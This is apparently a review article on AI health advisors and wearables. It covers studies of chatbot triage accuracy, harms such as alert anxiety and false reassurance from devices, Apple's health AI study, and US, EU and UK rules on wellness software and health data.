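| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 16 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 3–6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Under-triage overall | 52% | 17% | 50% | 21% |

In every free-text miss, the advice was to see a doctor the same day, and the sorting models placed it in level C. For ketoacidosis without measurements, the typical advice was to check glucose and ketones (acids that build up when insulin is short), see a doctor that day, and go to the emergency department if the results were high or the patient couldn't check. A patient with no ketone test who followed this advice would go to the emergency department. The sorting models placed it in level C because their instructions were to score the main recommendation and ignore any conditions attached to it.

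By a keyword count, 60% of the free-text answers made going to hospital depend on information the model didn't have. The patient could supply that information in a real conversation, and a connected glucose sensor might supply part of it automatically.

The format does not always shift results in the same direction. In an earlier experiment with a different asthma case, Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that three of five models recommended emergency care in 0 to 24% of runs when they had to choose a lettered answer, and in 100% when they could answer freely. So no simple correction can turn a test score into an estimate of performance in ordinary use.

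The format also can't explain all of ChatGPT Health's misses. When the asthma case included measurements, the other models given the original prompt sent the patient to the emergency department every time, while ChatGPT Health did so in 3 of 16 responses. This may be partly because ChatGPT Health ran on a smaller model, GPT-5 mini, according to the study log. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test ChatGPT Health because it wasn't available in Australia, so they took its answers from the original study's data. It missed one of the four emergencies in the basic versions they used. That 25% miss rate is a fairer comparison with their 17% than the 52% is, though it is based on only four answers.

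The dispute is partly medical, because the doctors disagreed about the asthma patient. The original study's three physicians, who had agreed closely, thought the patient clearly needed an emergency department, but the doctor who audited a sample of answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not. Leaving out the symptoms-only asthma vignette would lower ChatGPT Health's under-triage rate from 52% to 38%. Ramaswamy and colleagues do not appear to have published a response to the replication.

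### Asking before advising

Neither study let a model ask a question and receive the answer. Two sets of tests from August 2026 come closer.

*CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) reveals a patient's information in up to three stages and checks what the model recommends at each. If a patient writes only "I feel dizzy", the model should ask for more detail and give brief safety advice. If the patient then reports weakness on one side, the model should recommend emergency care. If they instead report that they had skipped a meal and recovered quickly, self-care at home might be enough.

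When the right step was to ask for more information, the 11 models did so in only 19% of cases. A short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented raised this to 33.5%. Most often they recommended a non-urgent appointment instead. They did better when the patient needed urgent care, recommending it in 73% of cases without the instruction and 76% with it.

Models also differed in which mistakes they made. With the instruction, GPT-5.5 missed 10% of urgent cases but recommended professional care in 57% of cases where the patient didn't need it or the model should have asked first. Gemini Pro did this in only 15% of those cases but missed 37% of the urgent ones.

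CARE-Bench probably understates how often models ask questions, because it assigns each reply to a single category. A reply that recommends an appointment and then asks whether the pain is getting worse may not count as asking. Hua and colleagues reasonably answer this with an example in which ChatGPT gave the dizzy patient self-care tips and a long list of emergency signs, then put the questions that mattered at the very end, where someone who is dizzy might never reach them.

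In CARE-Bench, the patient's next message is also the same whatever the model asked, so a good question gets no more information than a poor one. Zhu and colleagues avoid this by using simulated patients, based on 4,041 emergency department visits, who reveal their symptoms and history during the conversation. The models that drew out the most useful information were not consistently the best at judging urgency from a completed conversation, so developers need to test both skills.

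### What people do with the advice

Real patients may be harder to question than simulated ones. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues randomised 1,298 UK adults to use one of three language models or whatever source they would normally use. Each person imagined being the patient in one or two of ten scenarios and chose a level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

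When given the full scenario, the models chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the same models chose it in fewer than 44.2% of cases, no better than the comparison group. Both groups tended to underestimate the urgency.

The conversations suggest why. In 16 of the 30 that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important information, and users added more symptoms later in only seven of those. Small differences in wording mattered too. Two people described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, but one was advised to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

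The study tested models that are now old, including GPT-4o, and nobody in it was ill. Newer models might do better, especially if they ask more questions. But when Bean and colleagues repeated the experiment with simulated users, the simulated users did better than the real ones, and their results only weakly predicted the real users' results. A good score with simulated patients is therefore limited evidence that an advisor would work for Ruth.

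A connected watch could supply some details that people leave out, such as how long their heart rate has been high, but not whether they have chest pain. No study described here tests the whole path from a worrying reading, through questions, to a doctor's visit. VitalAgent's tests use long, previously collected device recordings, and they involve no users and measure no health outcomes.

People may not see a doctor even when the advisor correctly tells them to, as with the Manoa blood pressure app. A trial of advice to see a doctor would need to record who sought care, how soon, and what the doctor found. It would also need to follow people the advisor told to stay at home, to find any emergencies the advisor missed.

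## Anxiety, false reassurance and other harms to users

A missed emergency is the most serious failure, but many more users will get an unnecessary alert, a poor sleep score or a target that doesn't suit them. These outputs do harm only through what the user feels or does in response, so a study that tests only accuracy can't measure that harm.

The table shows how each harm develops, from the advisor's output to the injury, and grades the evidence. Trials provide the strongest evidence. In cohort studies, most people chose whether to use a device, so other differences between users and non-users can distort the results. Interviews and case reports can establish that a harm occurs, but not how often.

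| Harm | Path from output to injury | Best evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety and extra medical visits | An alert causes worry, then tests or procedures the person may not need | Cohorts |
| Preoccupation with sleep | A low score makes someone feel worse or try too hard to sleep | Short randomised experiments, with mixed results |
| False reassurance | A normal result, or no alert, leads someone to put off seeing a doctor | Interviews and a case report |
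| Disordered eating | A calorie or weight target encourages someone to eat too little | Surveys of calorie apps; conjecture for LLM advisors |
| Overexertion | A rising activity goal pushes someone past a safe limit | Conjecture |
| Overreliance | Someone follows the device against better evidence | Interviews; indirect support from the sleep experiments |
| Unequal benefit | The people who would gain most don't get usable advice | Cohorts and trial records |

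### Alerts, anxiety and medical visits

Most research on alert anxiety concerns atrial fibrillation, the irregular rhythm that many watches can detect. *Wearable Devices, Health Care Use, and Psychological Well-Being* (Rosman et al., 2024) combined survey answers and medical records for 172 patients who already had the condition, 83 of whom used a wearable. The wearable users were more preoccupied with their symptoms and more worried about their treatment than the other patients. About one in five said that irregular-rhythm alerts made them anxious, and about the same share always contacted their doctor after an alert. Over nine months, the wearable users had more ECGs, heart ultrasound scans and ablations, which destroy small areas of heart tissue to stop the abnormal rhythm.

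The researchers compared wearable users with similar patients who had no wearable, but they could match them only on characteristics they had measured. *Symptom Preoccupation in Atrial Fibrillation and its Association With Quality of Life* reports that fear of heart symptoms is common in these patients and is associated with greater use of health care. Worried patients may therefore be more likely both to buy a watch and to call the clinic. UNC Health's *Wearable devices can increase health anxiety* (2024), from Rosman's own university, acknowledges that it is unclear whether the patients needed to see a doctor.

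*Association of Wearable Device Use With Pulse Rate and Health Care Use*, a larger cohort study with similar findings, covers 16,320 patients with atrial fibrillation over 90 days. Wearable users received more care, especially ablations, but had pulse rates similar to those of non-users. This could mean that they received extra treatment without benefit, although pulse rate is a poor measure of whether an ablation helped. Some patients may also have bought a wearable because they were already considering the procedure.

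Alerts can also frighten people with no known heart problem. In *Evaluation of atrial fibrillation using wearable device signals*, researchers gave 6,765 adults an Apple Watch and a blood pressure monitor, and asked them to report any irregular-rhythm alert over about five months. They followed up 86 people. Of the 76 they assessed, 32 (42%) were anxious about the alert. Those 32 were about 0.5% of everyone given a watch. Of the 59 who sent in an ECG from the watch, 52 had a normal rhythm, but this does not prove their alerts were false, because atrial fibrillation comes and goes.

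*Utility of smart watches for identifying arrhythmias in children* reports that, among pediatric patients who used an Apple Watch recreationally to monitor their heart and had no rhythm disorder, 25% came to the clinic mainly because of an alert. But the watches also recorded some rhythm disorders that ordinary monitors had missed, so discouraging families from using them could also do harm.

Some evidence goes against the worry that false alerts make users anxious. *False Atrial Fibrillation Alerts from Smartwatches* (Tran, Filippaios and colleagues, 2023) studied 80 stroke survivors who wore a watch and a chest patch for 14 days in the Pulsewatch trial. The patch showed that ten had received false alerts. On a 21-point scale, the change in their anxiety scores was 1.1 points lower than the other participants' (95% interval from 3.6 lower to 1.4 higher). False alerts probably did not raise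 anxiety much, at least over two weeks.

Yet the same ten people rated their physical health 7.5 points lower relative to the others, on a 100-point scale, and felt less confident about managing their symptoms. Nearly all of the fall in physical health occurred among the five who got more than two false alerts. The trial randomised who got a watch, but not who got a false alert, and the analysis did not adjust for other differences. Extra heartbeats could have set off some of the alerts and made people feel unwell. When the researchers later tested a better algorithm on the same recordings, the number of false alerts fell from 35 to 6.

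Two other studies found no rise in anxiety, but neither tested alerts directly. In *Technology engagement is associated with higher perceived physical well-being in stroke patients*, anxiety changed about as much in people new to smartwatches as in previous owners. In *Association between heart rate variability metrics from a smartwatch and self-reported depression*, the average anxiety score of 47 young adults went from 3.0 to 2.5 over four weeks with a watch. That study had no comparison group, and its participants had little anxiety at the start.

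### What a bad sleep score does

Clinicians call a preoccupation with perfect sleep data orthosomnia. Someone who sees a poor score may try harder to sleep, and the effort may keep them awake. A poor score could also make people feel tired regardless of how they slept. Researchers can test this by giving people false scores, which separates the effect of the score from the effect of the sleep itself.

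In *Sham sleep feedback delivered via actigraphy biases daytime symptom reports*, Gavriloff and colleagues (2018) gave 63 people with insomnia made-up feedback about their sleep. When participants got up, a watch displayed feedback that they had slept well for a randomly chosen half and badly for the other half. By evening, the people given bad feedback felt less alert than the others, by 0.79 standard deviations, and sleepier, by 0.55, but the groups barely differed on a computer test of vigilance.

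The experiment had no group without feedback, so part of the difference between the groups may be a benefit of good feedback. Mood and alertness rose more by noon in people told they had slept well. In an earlier experiment, Semler and Harvey (2005) gave 22 people with insomnia false feedback on three mornings, and the participants also reported more sleepiness after bad feedback.

People without insomnia may be less affected. Robson, Ellis and Elder (2022), in *Poor false sleep feedback does not affect pre-sleep cognitive arousal*, emailed people a false sleep score of either 22 or 92 out of 100 and said it was based on their sleep diaries. Among the 46 people with complete data, the score had no detectable effect on how alert their minds were at bedtime, how they slept over the next week, or how anxious they felt. But each person got only one score, while a watch gives one every morning.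 Participants also recorded their own sleep in diaries, so the study could have missed changes they didn't notice.

Real sleep data can even help people with insomnia if someone explains it. Spina, Andrillon and colleagues (2023), in *Does providing feedback and guidance on sleep perceptions using sleep wearables*, asked 113 adults with insomnia symptoms to wear a Fitbit for five weeks. One group saw its sleep data and had a session on why a device and its wearer can disagree about how the wearer slept. The other group couldn't see its data and received general sleep education. Afterwards, insomnia was 0.51 standard deviations less severe in the first group, and anxiety did not differ meaningfully between the groups.

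The trial can't separate the effect of the data from the effect of the explanation. Fitbits also tend to overestimate sleep in people with insomnia, so the data may have been comforting partly because they were wrong.

A trial of sleep messages to Japanese workers, *Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention for Stabilizing Sleep Hours of Japanese Workers*, also found a benefit. People slept longer after feedback, mainly those with less healthy sleep habits. But *Sleep Health, Individual Characteristics, Lifestyle Factors, and Marathon Completion Time* reports that London Marathon runners who used sleep trackers in 2016 were less satisfied with their sleep, perhaps because poor sleepers were more likely to buy a tracker.

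The experiments suggest a simple precaution. Ruth's advisor could ask how rested she felt before showing her score, so that the score wouldn't influence her answer. It could also leave out the score on days when the score wouldn't change the advice.

### When no alert feels like good news

The absence of an alert is weak evidence that a user's blood pressure or heart rhythm is normal. In *Smart Watches Detect Atrial Fibrillation After Stroke, Sensitivity Depends Episode Duration* (Uhe, 2026), a trial of two smartwatches in people who had recently had a stroke, detection depended largely on how long each episode of atrial fibrillation lasted and how long people wore the watch.

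Participants in the Pulsewatch trial wore their smartwatches for an average of four hours a day, according to Naeem, Jones and colleagues (2024) in *Income in Relation to Psychosocial Factors Among Stroke Survivors using Smartwatches*. If someone wears a watch for one four-hour stretch a day, a one-hour episode of abnormal heart rhythm that starts at a random time has only a 21% chance of overlapping with it, and a 12-hour episode has a 67% chance. The absence of an alert can mean that the rhythm was normal, the signal was poor or the watch wasn't being worn.

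It is less certain that people put off care because of this. In interviews for *Patient experiences with a smartwatch 1L-ECG versus traditional Holter monitoring*, patients said that a normal result from a watch ECG made them feel safe. The case report *The electrocardiogram on the wrist* warns of a false sense of security because untrained users can't judge what such an ECG can detect. For example, a reading of "sinus rhythm" does not rule out a heart attack, so someone with chest pain who takes it as an all-clear could delay urgent treatment.

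Neither source measured a delay. To do that, researchers would have to record when symptoms began and when people sought care, then compare people whose watch had shown nothing wrong with similar people who had no watch. The watch users could turn out to seek care later or sooner, because watches also find disease that would otherwise go unnoticed. In *A Prospective Real-World Study Evaluating the Feasibility and Diagnostic Yield*, 57 of the 77 watch ECGs that patients with palpitations sent in showed a rhythm disorder.

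An advisor could reduce the risk of false reassurance by reporting how much it had checked. A message such as "Your watch checked your heart rhythm on two of the last seven days" is harder to mistake for evidence of good health than a screen with no alerts.

### Calorie, weight and training targets

Someone recovering from anorexia might ask an advisor for help getting leaner. The advisor sets a calorie target, and the app congratulates her when she eats less than that. Her resting heart rate then falls. This usually means better fitness in a runner, but it can be a danger sign in someone who is starving. Software that treats every fall in heart rate as progress would congratulate her again.

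Surveys have linked calorie-counting apps with symptoms of eating disorders, but this may be because people who already have symptoms are drawn to the apps. In a 2021 trial, Hahn and colleagues had female students count calories in an app for about a month and found no harm to their mental health, but they included only women at low risk of an eating disorder. The people most likely to be harmed remain untested, and it is unknown whether a conversational coach is better or worse for them than a plain calorie counter.

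A developer could refuse weight-loss goals for underweight users, but many people with eating disorders are not underweight. Asking about past eating disorders before setting any target would also help, as would letting users hide calories and weight.

Training targets pose a different danger to people with myalgic encephalomyelitis, also called chronic fatigue syndrome (ME/CFS), and to some people with long COVID. Exertion that a healthy person would hardly notice can make their symptoms much worse, often a day or two later and sometimes for weeks. British guidelines advise against exercise programmes with fixed increases for ME/CFS, but an adaptive step goal can work the same way.

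Suppose a man with ME/CFS averages 3,000 steps a day. On a good Monday, a prompt encourages him to walk 5,000. He does, and by Wednesday he can't get out of bed. A learning algorithm that scores each prompt by the steps taken in the next 24 hours, as PEARL's did, would count Monday's prompt as a success. It would not connect the prompt with Wednesday's collapse and might respond to that day's low step count with more encouragement.

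The same watch could help him if it warned him as he approached a limit instead of urging him towards a goal. No one knows whether advisors have caused relapses, and researchers can't find out from trials that exclude people who can't safely exercise.

Healthy people can exercise too much, too. Ruth might run on a sore shin because her plan includes a run. In Lee and colleagues' health-age study, some of the plans that clinicians reviewed recommended more steps to very active people who were short of sleep.

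### Relying on the device too much

Relying on a device is reasonable when it is right more often than the person would be. In *Experiences of Patients With Atrial Fibrillation Using Technology to Personalize Self-Care Decision-Making*, patients described using trackers to "self-diagnose" episodes and to decide when to cut back on alcohol, caffeine or social commitments. They valued this, particularly those whose episodes caused no symptoms. But a patient who gives up seeing friends because of a chance pattern in the data loses their company without any benefit to their health.

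The best experimental support comes from the false sleep scores, because people with insomnia adjusted their view of their own alertness to match them. Language models could strengthen this tendency by adding a fluent explanation, and in tests of Google's health agent, people trusted answers far more when they had citations. But people don't always accept what a device recommends. Patients in one insulin trial rejected about a fifth of the doses the software recommended.

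Researchers could measure overreliance directly by adding harmless mistakes to some of the advice and counting how many users notice. For example, the advisor could tell a user that she slept badly when she knows she slept well, and the researchers could see whether she questions it or cancels her run.

### Who gets the benefit

Younger and more educated people are more likely to own wearables. In Naeem and colleagues' study, 18% of people with household incomes below $50,000 already owned a smartwatch, compared with 32% of those with higher incomes. With only 95 participants, this difference could be due to chance.

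Unequal ownership can widen a relative gap in health even if the device works equally well for everyone. Suppose a poorer group of 10,000 people has 200 undiagnosed cases of atrial fibrillation and a richer group of the same size has 100. If 18% of the poorer group and 32% of the richer group own watches, and the watches find half of their owners' cases, they will find 18 cases in the poorer group and 16 in the richer one. That leaves 182 people undiagnosed in the poorer group and 84 in the richer one, so the poorer group goes from having twice as many undiagnosed cases to about 2.2 times as many.

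People must also keep using the device. In the study of patients with palpitations, everyone already owned a smartwatch and more than half had been to university, yet only 31 of 59 sent in an ECG. Some of the others may not have sent one because they had no palpitations during the study.

Giving people watches would remove one barrier. Lower-income participants in Pulsewatch wore theirs for 3.8 hours a day, about as long as higher-income participants did, but scored 2.8 points higher on the anxiety scale by the end. Monitoring may be harder on people with less money, but the watches may also have had nothing to do with the difference. At the start, 55% of the lower-income group had at least mild anxiety, compared with 18% of the higher-income group, and the analysis of anxiety apparently did not adjust for this.

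Advice may also fit some users badly because the studies behind it left them out. Pulsewatch excluded people who could not read or speak English. Spina and colleagues excluded people who worked night shifts, and Robson and colleagues excluded all current shift workers. A nurse who works nights and sleeps from 9 a.m. to 3 p.m. can't assume that either of the last two results applies to her. If an advisor treats her daytime sleep as a nap and tells her to go to bed earlier, following the advice won't help her.

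### How harm would come to light

Trials can record harms as they happen, but only if researchers ask participants about them. Spina and colleagues asked about adverse effects at every contact, including check-in calls one and four weeks after the start, and again in a final questionnaire, which is much better than waiting for people to complain. Small trials still miss uncommon harms. The four-week watch study reported no adverse effects in 47 people, but the true rate could be as high as 6%. Trials also tend to exclude the people most at risk, and few last long enough to reveal delayed diagnoses.

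Incident databases collect failures from many sources, but an entry does not necessarily record an injury. The OECD entry *ChatGPT Health Delivers Inaccurate and Alarmist Health Assessments from Apple Health Data* is based on the Washington Post test in which ChatGPT gave a reporter's heart health a failing grade. It lists psychological harm and physical injury as harm types, but describes no injured user, only the risk that people will rely on such answers. AI wrote the summary and the reasons for classifying the case as an incident. Counting entries like this would measure press coverage as much as harm.

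Complaints, such as those about invented workouts in Google Health, can't show how common a harm is either. They also depend on users noticing the harm and connecting it with the advisor. Users may well complain about a false alarm, but may never realize that their atrial fibrillation went untreated for a year because the watch showed nothing.

Large cohorts can reveal rarer harms if participants stay in them. The Apple Heart Study enrolled 419,297 people, and 2,161 of them received an irregular-pulse notification. According to *Wearable Devices for Arrhythmia Detection*, only 450 of those notified, about one in five, returned an ECG patch with usable data. The rest may have been less worried or may have gone straight to their own doctors, so the 450 are not a reliable guide to how notifications affected everyone who received them.

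### Apple's study of health AI

In November 2026, Apple began a much larger study of health chatbots, the Apple Health AI Usage Study, which it says can enrol up to 200,000 people in the United States aged 21 or over. Participants ask health questions in an app built with OpenEvidence, a company whose AI tool doctors use to search medical research. The answers link to the research behind them. Participants can also share data such as resting heart rate, sleep, activity and laboratory results. The app is supposed to detect certain worrying questions and suggest that the person contact a clinician.

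Apple's study will examine whether people trust and understand its health chatbot's answers and what they do afterwards, including how they prepare for medical appointments. Participants can rate answers and will complete occasional surveys, according to ABC News' *Apple launches an AI health chatbot as part of a research study* (2026). AppleInsider's *New Apple health study* (2026) describes the study as year-long.

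The study could fill some gaps by showing which answers people misread, how often they share their data, and whether they report seeing a doctor when the app suggests it. If many participants mistake a cautious answer for an all-clear, Apple could learn this from its surveys and change the wording.

Apple's study is less suited to showing whether the advice helps or harms users. Apple's announcement mentions no comparison group. Without one, the researchers can't tell whether participants who become more anxious or put off a doctor's visit would have done so anyway. People who share their data may also differ from those who don't, for instance by being more interested in their health. Apple could test the effect of personal data by randomising when the app uses it, among people who have agreed to share it.

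Even a randomised study of this size would miss a small increase in a rare harm. Suppose one person in 1,000 would go to an emergency department with palpitations during the study without the advisor, and the advisor raises that rate by 10%. With 100,000 people in each group, the researchers would expect 100 visits in the group without the advisor and 110 in the group with it, a difference that chance could easily produce. They would probably detect a doubling, to 200 visits, if they had complete records of who went.

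Participants also need an iPhone 15 Pro or a later model that can run Apple's AI features. The results will therefore come from people who have fairly new, expensive phones and volunteered to try a health chatbot. They may be more comfortable with the technology than many later users.

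## Rules for medical claims and health data

A company's intended use for an advisor mainly determines whether it must get the advisor reviewed before selling it and report injuries afterwards. Regulators mostly don't apply these requirements to software that only helps people exercise or sleep better, but they usually classify software that helps diagnose or treat a disease as a medical device. They assess each function separately, so one watch can contain both kinds of software.

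### Intended use in the United States

American law defines a medical device by its intended use, such as diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. In 2016, Congress excluded some software from this definition, including software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it applies the rule in its guidance *General Wellness* (2026), revised on 6 January. The guidance is not binding, but it indicates which products the agency is likely to act against.

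A wellness product must be intended only for wellness and be low risk, which rules out anything that pierces the skin. A company may advertise that its app improves fitness, or that exercise may help reduce the risk of high blood pressure, but not that the app treats high blood pressure. At a town hall about the guidance, FDA staff said that products making disease-related wellness claims do not sense physiological values. The maker of an app that logs meals therefore has more freedom to mention diabetes than the maker of a watch that estimates blood pressure.

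A table in the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* shows that some wellness products have firmer legal protection than others. Software unrelated to disease is outside the legal definition of a device. Software that mentions disease and all wellness hardware avoid the device rules only because the FDA chooses not to enforce them, and it can change that choice quickly. According to *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026), the agency made the January revisions without asking for public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size.

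The FDA does not check whether wellness products comply with its rules on premarket review, manufacturing quality or injury reporting. If a virtual coach's rising step goals caused relapses in people with ME/CFS, the FDA would not expect a report from the company. The agency also warns that classifying a product as a wellness product does not establish that it is safe or effective.

The January revision mainly concerns optical sensors. A watch may now display blood pressure as a wellness measure if the company has validated the values. The FDA has set no specific requirements for validation, and a company's own tests can be enough. The agency encourages companies to publish the results but does not require them to.

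A glucose sensor with a filament under the skin can't qualify as a general wellness product, but separate software that gives wellness advice based on its readings may. Dexcom added such a feature, which uses generative AI, to its over-the-counter sensors in 2024 and said the feature needed no premarket submission, according to MedTech Dive.

Another exemption covers software that supports health professionals, provided the professional can check the basis for each recommendation and the software doesn't analyse signals from a sensor. Squire Patton Boggs' *FDA continues to ease regulatory hurdles for wearable health products* notes that the FDA revised its guidance on this exemption twice in January. Consumer advisors can't use the exemption because they advise patients. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) confirms that the agency's other policies still apply to device software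 for patients and caregivers. A software function that suggests changing a medicine could therefore be exempt if it shows the suggestion and the reasons to a doctor, but a device function if it shows the suggestion to the patient.

### Three sentences about the same heart rate

Suppose Ruth's resting heart rate has averaged 102 beats per minute for three days, compared with her usual 56. The table uses the FDA's guidance to classify three things an advisor might tell her.

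| Message to Ruth | Likely status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Your resting heart rate is 46 beats above your usual 56, so take it easy today." | Wellness | Compares her with her own baseline and relates the result to recovery |
| "Your resting heart rate has been high for three days. If you can't explain it, ask your doctor." | Wellness | Suggests seeing a professional without naming a condition or a clinical threshold |
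| "Your resting heart rate is over 100, which is tachycardia. You need a beta-blocker." | Medical device | Names a condition, gives its threshold and recommends treatment |

The second message resembles an example that FDA staff gave at the town hall. The software may use 100 beats per minute, the usual clinical threshold for tachycardia (a fast heart rate), to trigger the message, but it may not show that number as a threshold or name the condition. It may show numbers based on Ruth's own usual range, but may not use colours or sounds that mark the reading as abnormal, so a red warning symbol could turn the second message into a device function.

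These limits can make a message less useful. A wellness notice can suggest that Ruth see a doctor, but the FDA treats prompts to take specific clinical action as a reason to regulate the product, even though someone with chest pain needs such a prompt. Neither of the January documents specifically mentions AI, and it is unclear how the rule applies when a user types "my chest hurts" to a wellness chatbot. The FDA seems unlikely to punish a company for telling that user to call an ambulance, but it would help if the guidance explicitly allowed it.

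### The WHOOP dispute

WHOOP's Blood Pressure Insights feature gives users a daily estimate of their blood pressure. WHOOP told the FDA, in meetings and a letter in May and June 2025, that the feature was for wellness and not a medical device. The FDA disagreed and sent WHOOP a warning letter on 14 July, *WHOOP, Inc. MARCS-CMS 709755* (2025).

The FDA argued that a blood pressure estimate is inherently associated with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, whatever its stated purpose. It also cited WHOOP's colour-coded gauge and its claim to offer "medical-grade" insights. WHOOP's disclaimers did not change the agency's view, partly because some people were already using the feature to monitor their hypertension.

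The FDA also considered the feature too risky to qualify for the wellness policy. If the feature gave someone with hypertension a falsely low estimate, they might dismiss a high reading at the clinic as nerves and go untreated.

WHOOP refused to disable its blood pressure feature, Bloomberg Law's *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* (2025) reported in August. The company said it had trained its model on more than 32,000 sleep sessions from over 11,000 members and validated it against clinical readings, according to SGB Media's *Whoop gets a win for BPI feature*.

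The FDA's January guidance then gave the example of a wrist device, very similar to WHOOP's, that reports blood pressure as part of assessing activity and recovery. Such a device counts as a wellness product if its maker has validated the values and makes no medical claims. In June 2026, the FDA closed the case with a second letter, *WHOOP, Inc. MARCS-CMS 709755* (2026). The agency cited the new guidance and WHOOP's changes to the feature and its labelling, and said its decision applied only to the modified feature.

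WHOOP got most of what it wanted, but the FDA's original concern about false reassurance still seems right. A low number can mislead a person with hypertension even if the label calls it a wellness estimate. Validation reduces this risk, but the FDA has not set a minimum accuracy.

The outcome also looks odd compared with Apple's hypertension notification, which the FDA cleared as a medical device in September 2025 even though it gives no blood pressure value. WHOOP's feature gives a value and can avoid review as long as the company doesn't link it to hypertension. The FDA treats them differently because their intended uses differ, but Apple's feature doesn't seem riskier.

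In its small print, Google limits Health Guardian's blood pressure feature to wellness and information. That alone does not make it a wellness product, because the FDA also considers the advertising, the user interface and what the software does.

### Europe and Britain

Whether the European Union's Medical Device Regulation applies to software also depends on its intended purpose, and software for lifestyle and well-being is excluded. Software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment decisions is normally in class IIa or higher, so an independent organisation has to assess it before sale. An advisor that sends messages like the third one to Ruth would probably be in that group.

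Under the AI Act, an AI medical device is high-risk if the device rules require an independent assessment. High-risk systems need risk management, activity logs and human oversight. A wellness coach usually falls outside this category, but since August 2026 companies have had to tell users that they are talking to an AI, unless it is obvious.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, delayed them (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). The deadline for AI in medical devices moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used for emergency patient triage, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*). The Medical Device Regulation continues to apply in the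 meantime.

With some exceptions, the EU's AI Office supervises AI systems whose provider also makes the underlying model, according to Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*. These systems could include a wellness coach like Google's, which runs on the company's own Gemini models.

European lawmakers have not settled how the AI rules and medical device law should fit together. Parliament wanted to move the AI requirements into device law, but the member states insisted on keeping both sets of rules (MedTech Europe, *News AI Digital Health Newsletter*). A separate proposal from December 2025 would make device law the main framework (Taylor Wessing, *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*) and change how the EU classifies medical software (Al-Faruque, 2026, *EU Commission MDR/IVDR includes changes to medical device software classification*). Parliament's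 health committee has kept most of the proposal (RAPS, *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*), but the full Parliament and the member states must also agree.

Great Britain regulates medical software under its Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which also apply according to a product's intended purpose. It has no equivalent of the EU's AI Act. Under the 2002 regulations, much medical software is in the lowest risk class, so manufacturers can declare compliance themselves, without the independent assessment that the same software might need in the EU. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules.

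### When the model changes

Device rules assume that software stays the same until its manufacturer releases a new version. The manufacturer tests that version, and a change that could significantly affect safety may need a new review. An LLM advisor can also change when the company edits its instructions to the model or retrains it. If the model comes from an outside provider, that provider may update it, which could suddenly change the advice without the company doing anything.

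In the United States, a manufacturer can get some changes approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes what will change, how the manufacturer will test it and which results are good enough. This works well if the tests can detect a deterioration. Suppose the old model misses 4 of 200 test emergencies and the new one misses 8. The miss rate doubles from 2% to 4%, but the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a decrease of about 1 percentage point to an increase of about 5. The manufacturer would need to test each model on about 1,100 emergencies to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size, if the two sets of cases are independent.

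In its 18 August discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA asked for ideas on these problems. The options range from keeping internal records of a change to getting FDA authorisation before making it, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Model developers could also give the FDA confidential information about their models for device manufacturers to cite in their applications. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that this would be voluntary and that the device manufacturer would still have to evaluate the finished product.

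The FDA also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. For an advisor that triages symptoms, monitoring would have to cover the people it told to stay at home, not just those who complain.

A chatbot can start with general information and become more directive over a long conversation. A user might ask what raises the resting heart rate, then mention a new medicine, then ask whether to skip tonight's tablet. If the chatbot answers yes, it has given treatment advice, regardless of its terms of use. Testing it on single questions would not reveal this shift.

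The discussion paper proposes no new rules. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the FDA received hundreds of comments by the October deadline. Covington expects formal policy could take months or years, since the agency published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and the main guidance followed years later. When MedTech Dive published its report, the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with AI, none of which used generative AI.

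The EU's AI Act has a similar provision for planned changes. Changes that a provider describes in the first assessment do not require a new assessment. An unexpected update from an outside model supplier would be hard to describe in advance.

### Where one heart-rate reading goes

Ruth's watch records a resting heart rate of 63 and sends it to her phone. From there it may go to the watch company, an AI provider and her doctor, with different rules for each copy.

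| Where the copy is | Who controls it | Main US rules | AI training and deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch and phone | Ruth | Few, until a company receives it | Ruth can delete it, but copies elsewhere remain |
| Watch company | The company | Consumer protection law, the breach notification rule, state health-data laws | Depends on the terms, her consent and her state |
| AI provider hired by the watch company | The watch company, through a contract | The same laws, plus the contract | The contract should settle both |
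| AI provider Ruth connects herself | The AI provider | Same as for the watch company | Depends on the provider's terms with Ruth |
| Her doctor's records | The clinic | HIPAA, the federal medical privacy law | She can see the record and ask for corrections, but usually can't have it deleted |

HIPAA applies to health providers, insurers and the companies that work for them, not to health data in general. If a patient tells her clinic to send her records to a chatbot company, HIPAA still covers the clinic's copy but usually not the company's.

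The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the Health Breach Notification Rule against many health apps and trackers that HIPAA doesn't cover. Their makers must tell users about a breach within 60 days. A breach includes sharing data without the user's permission, so a company can violate the rule without being hacked.

Some states go further. Washington's My Health My Data Act requires companies to get consent before collecting health data they don't need to provide the service a person requested. A company must also delete a person's data on request and pass the request on to others who received the data, though it may take up to six months to delete backups. Residents can also sue under the act, which they can't do under HIPAA.

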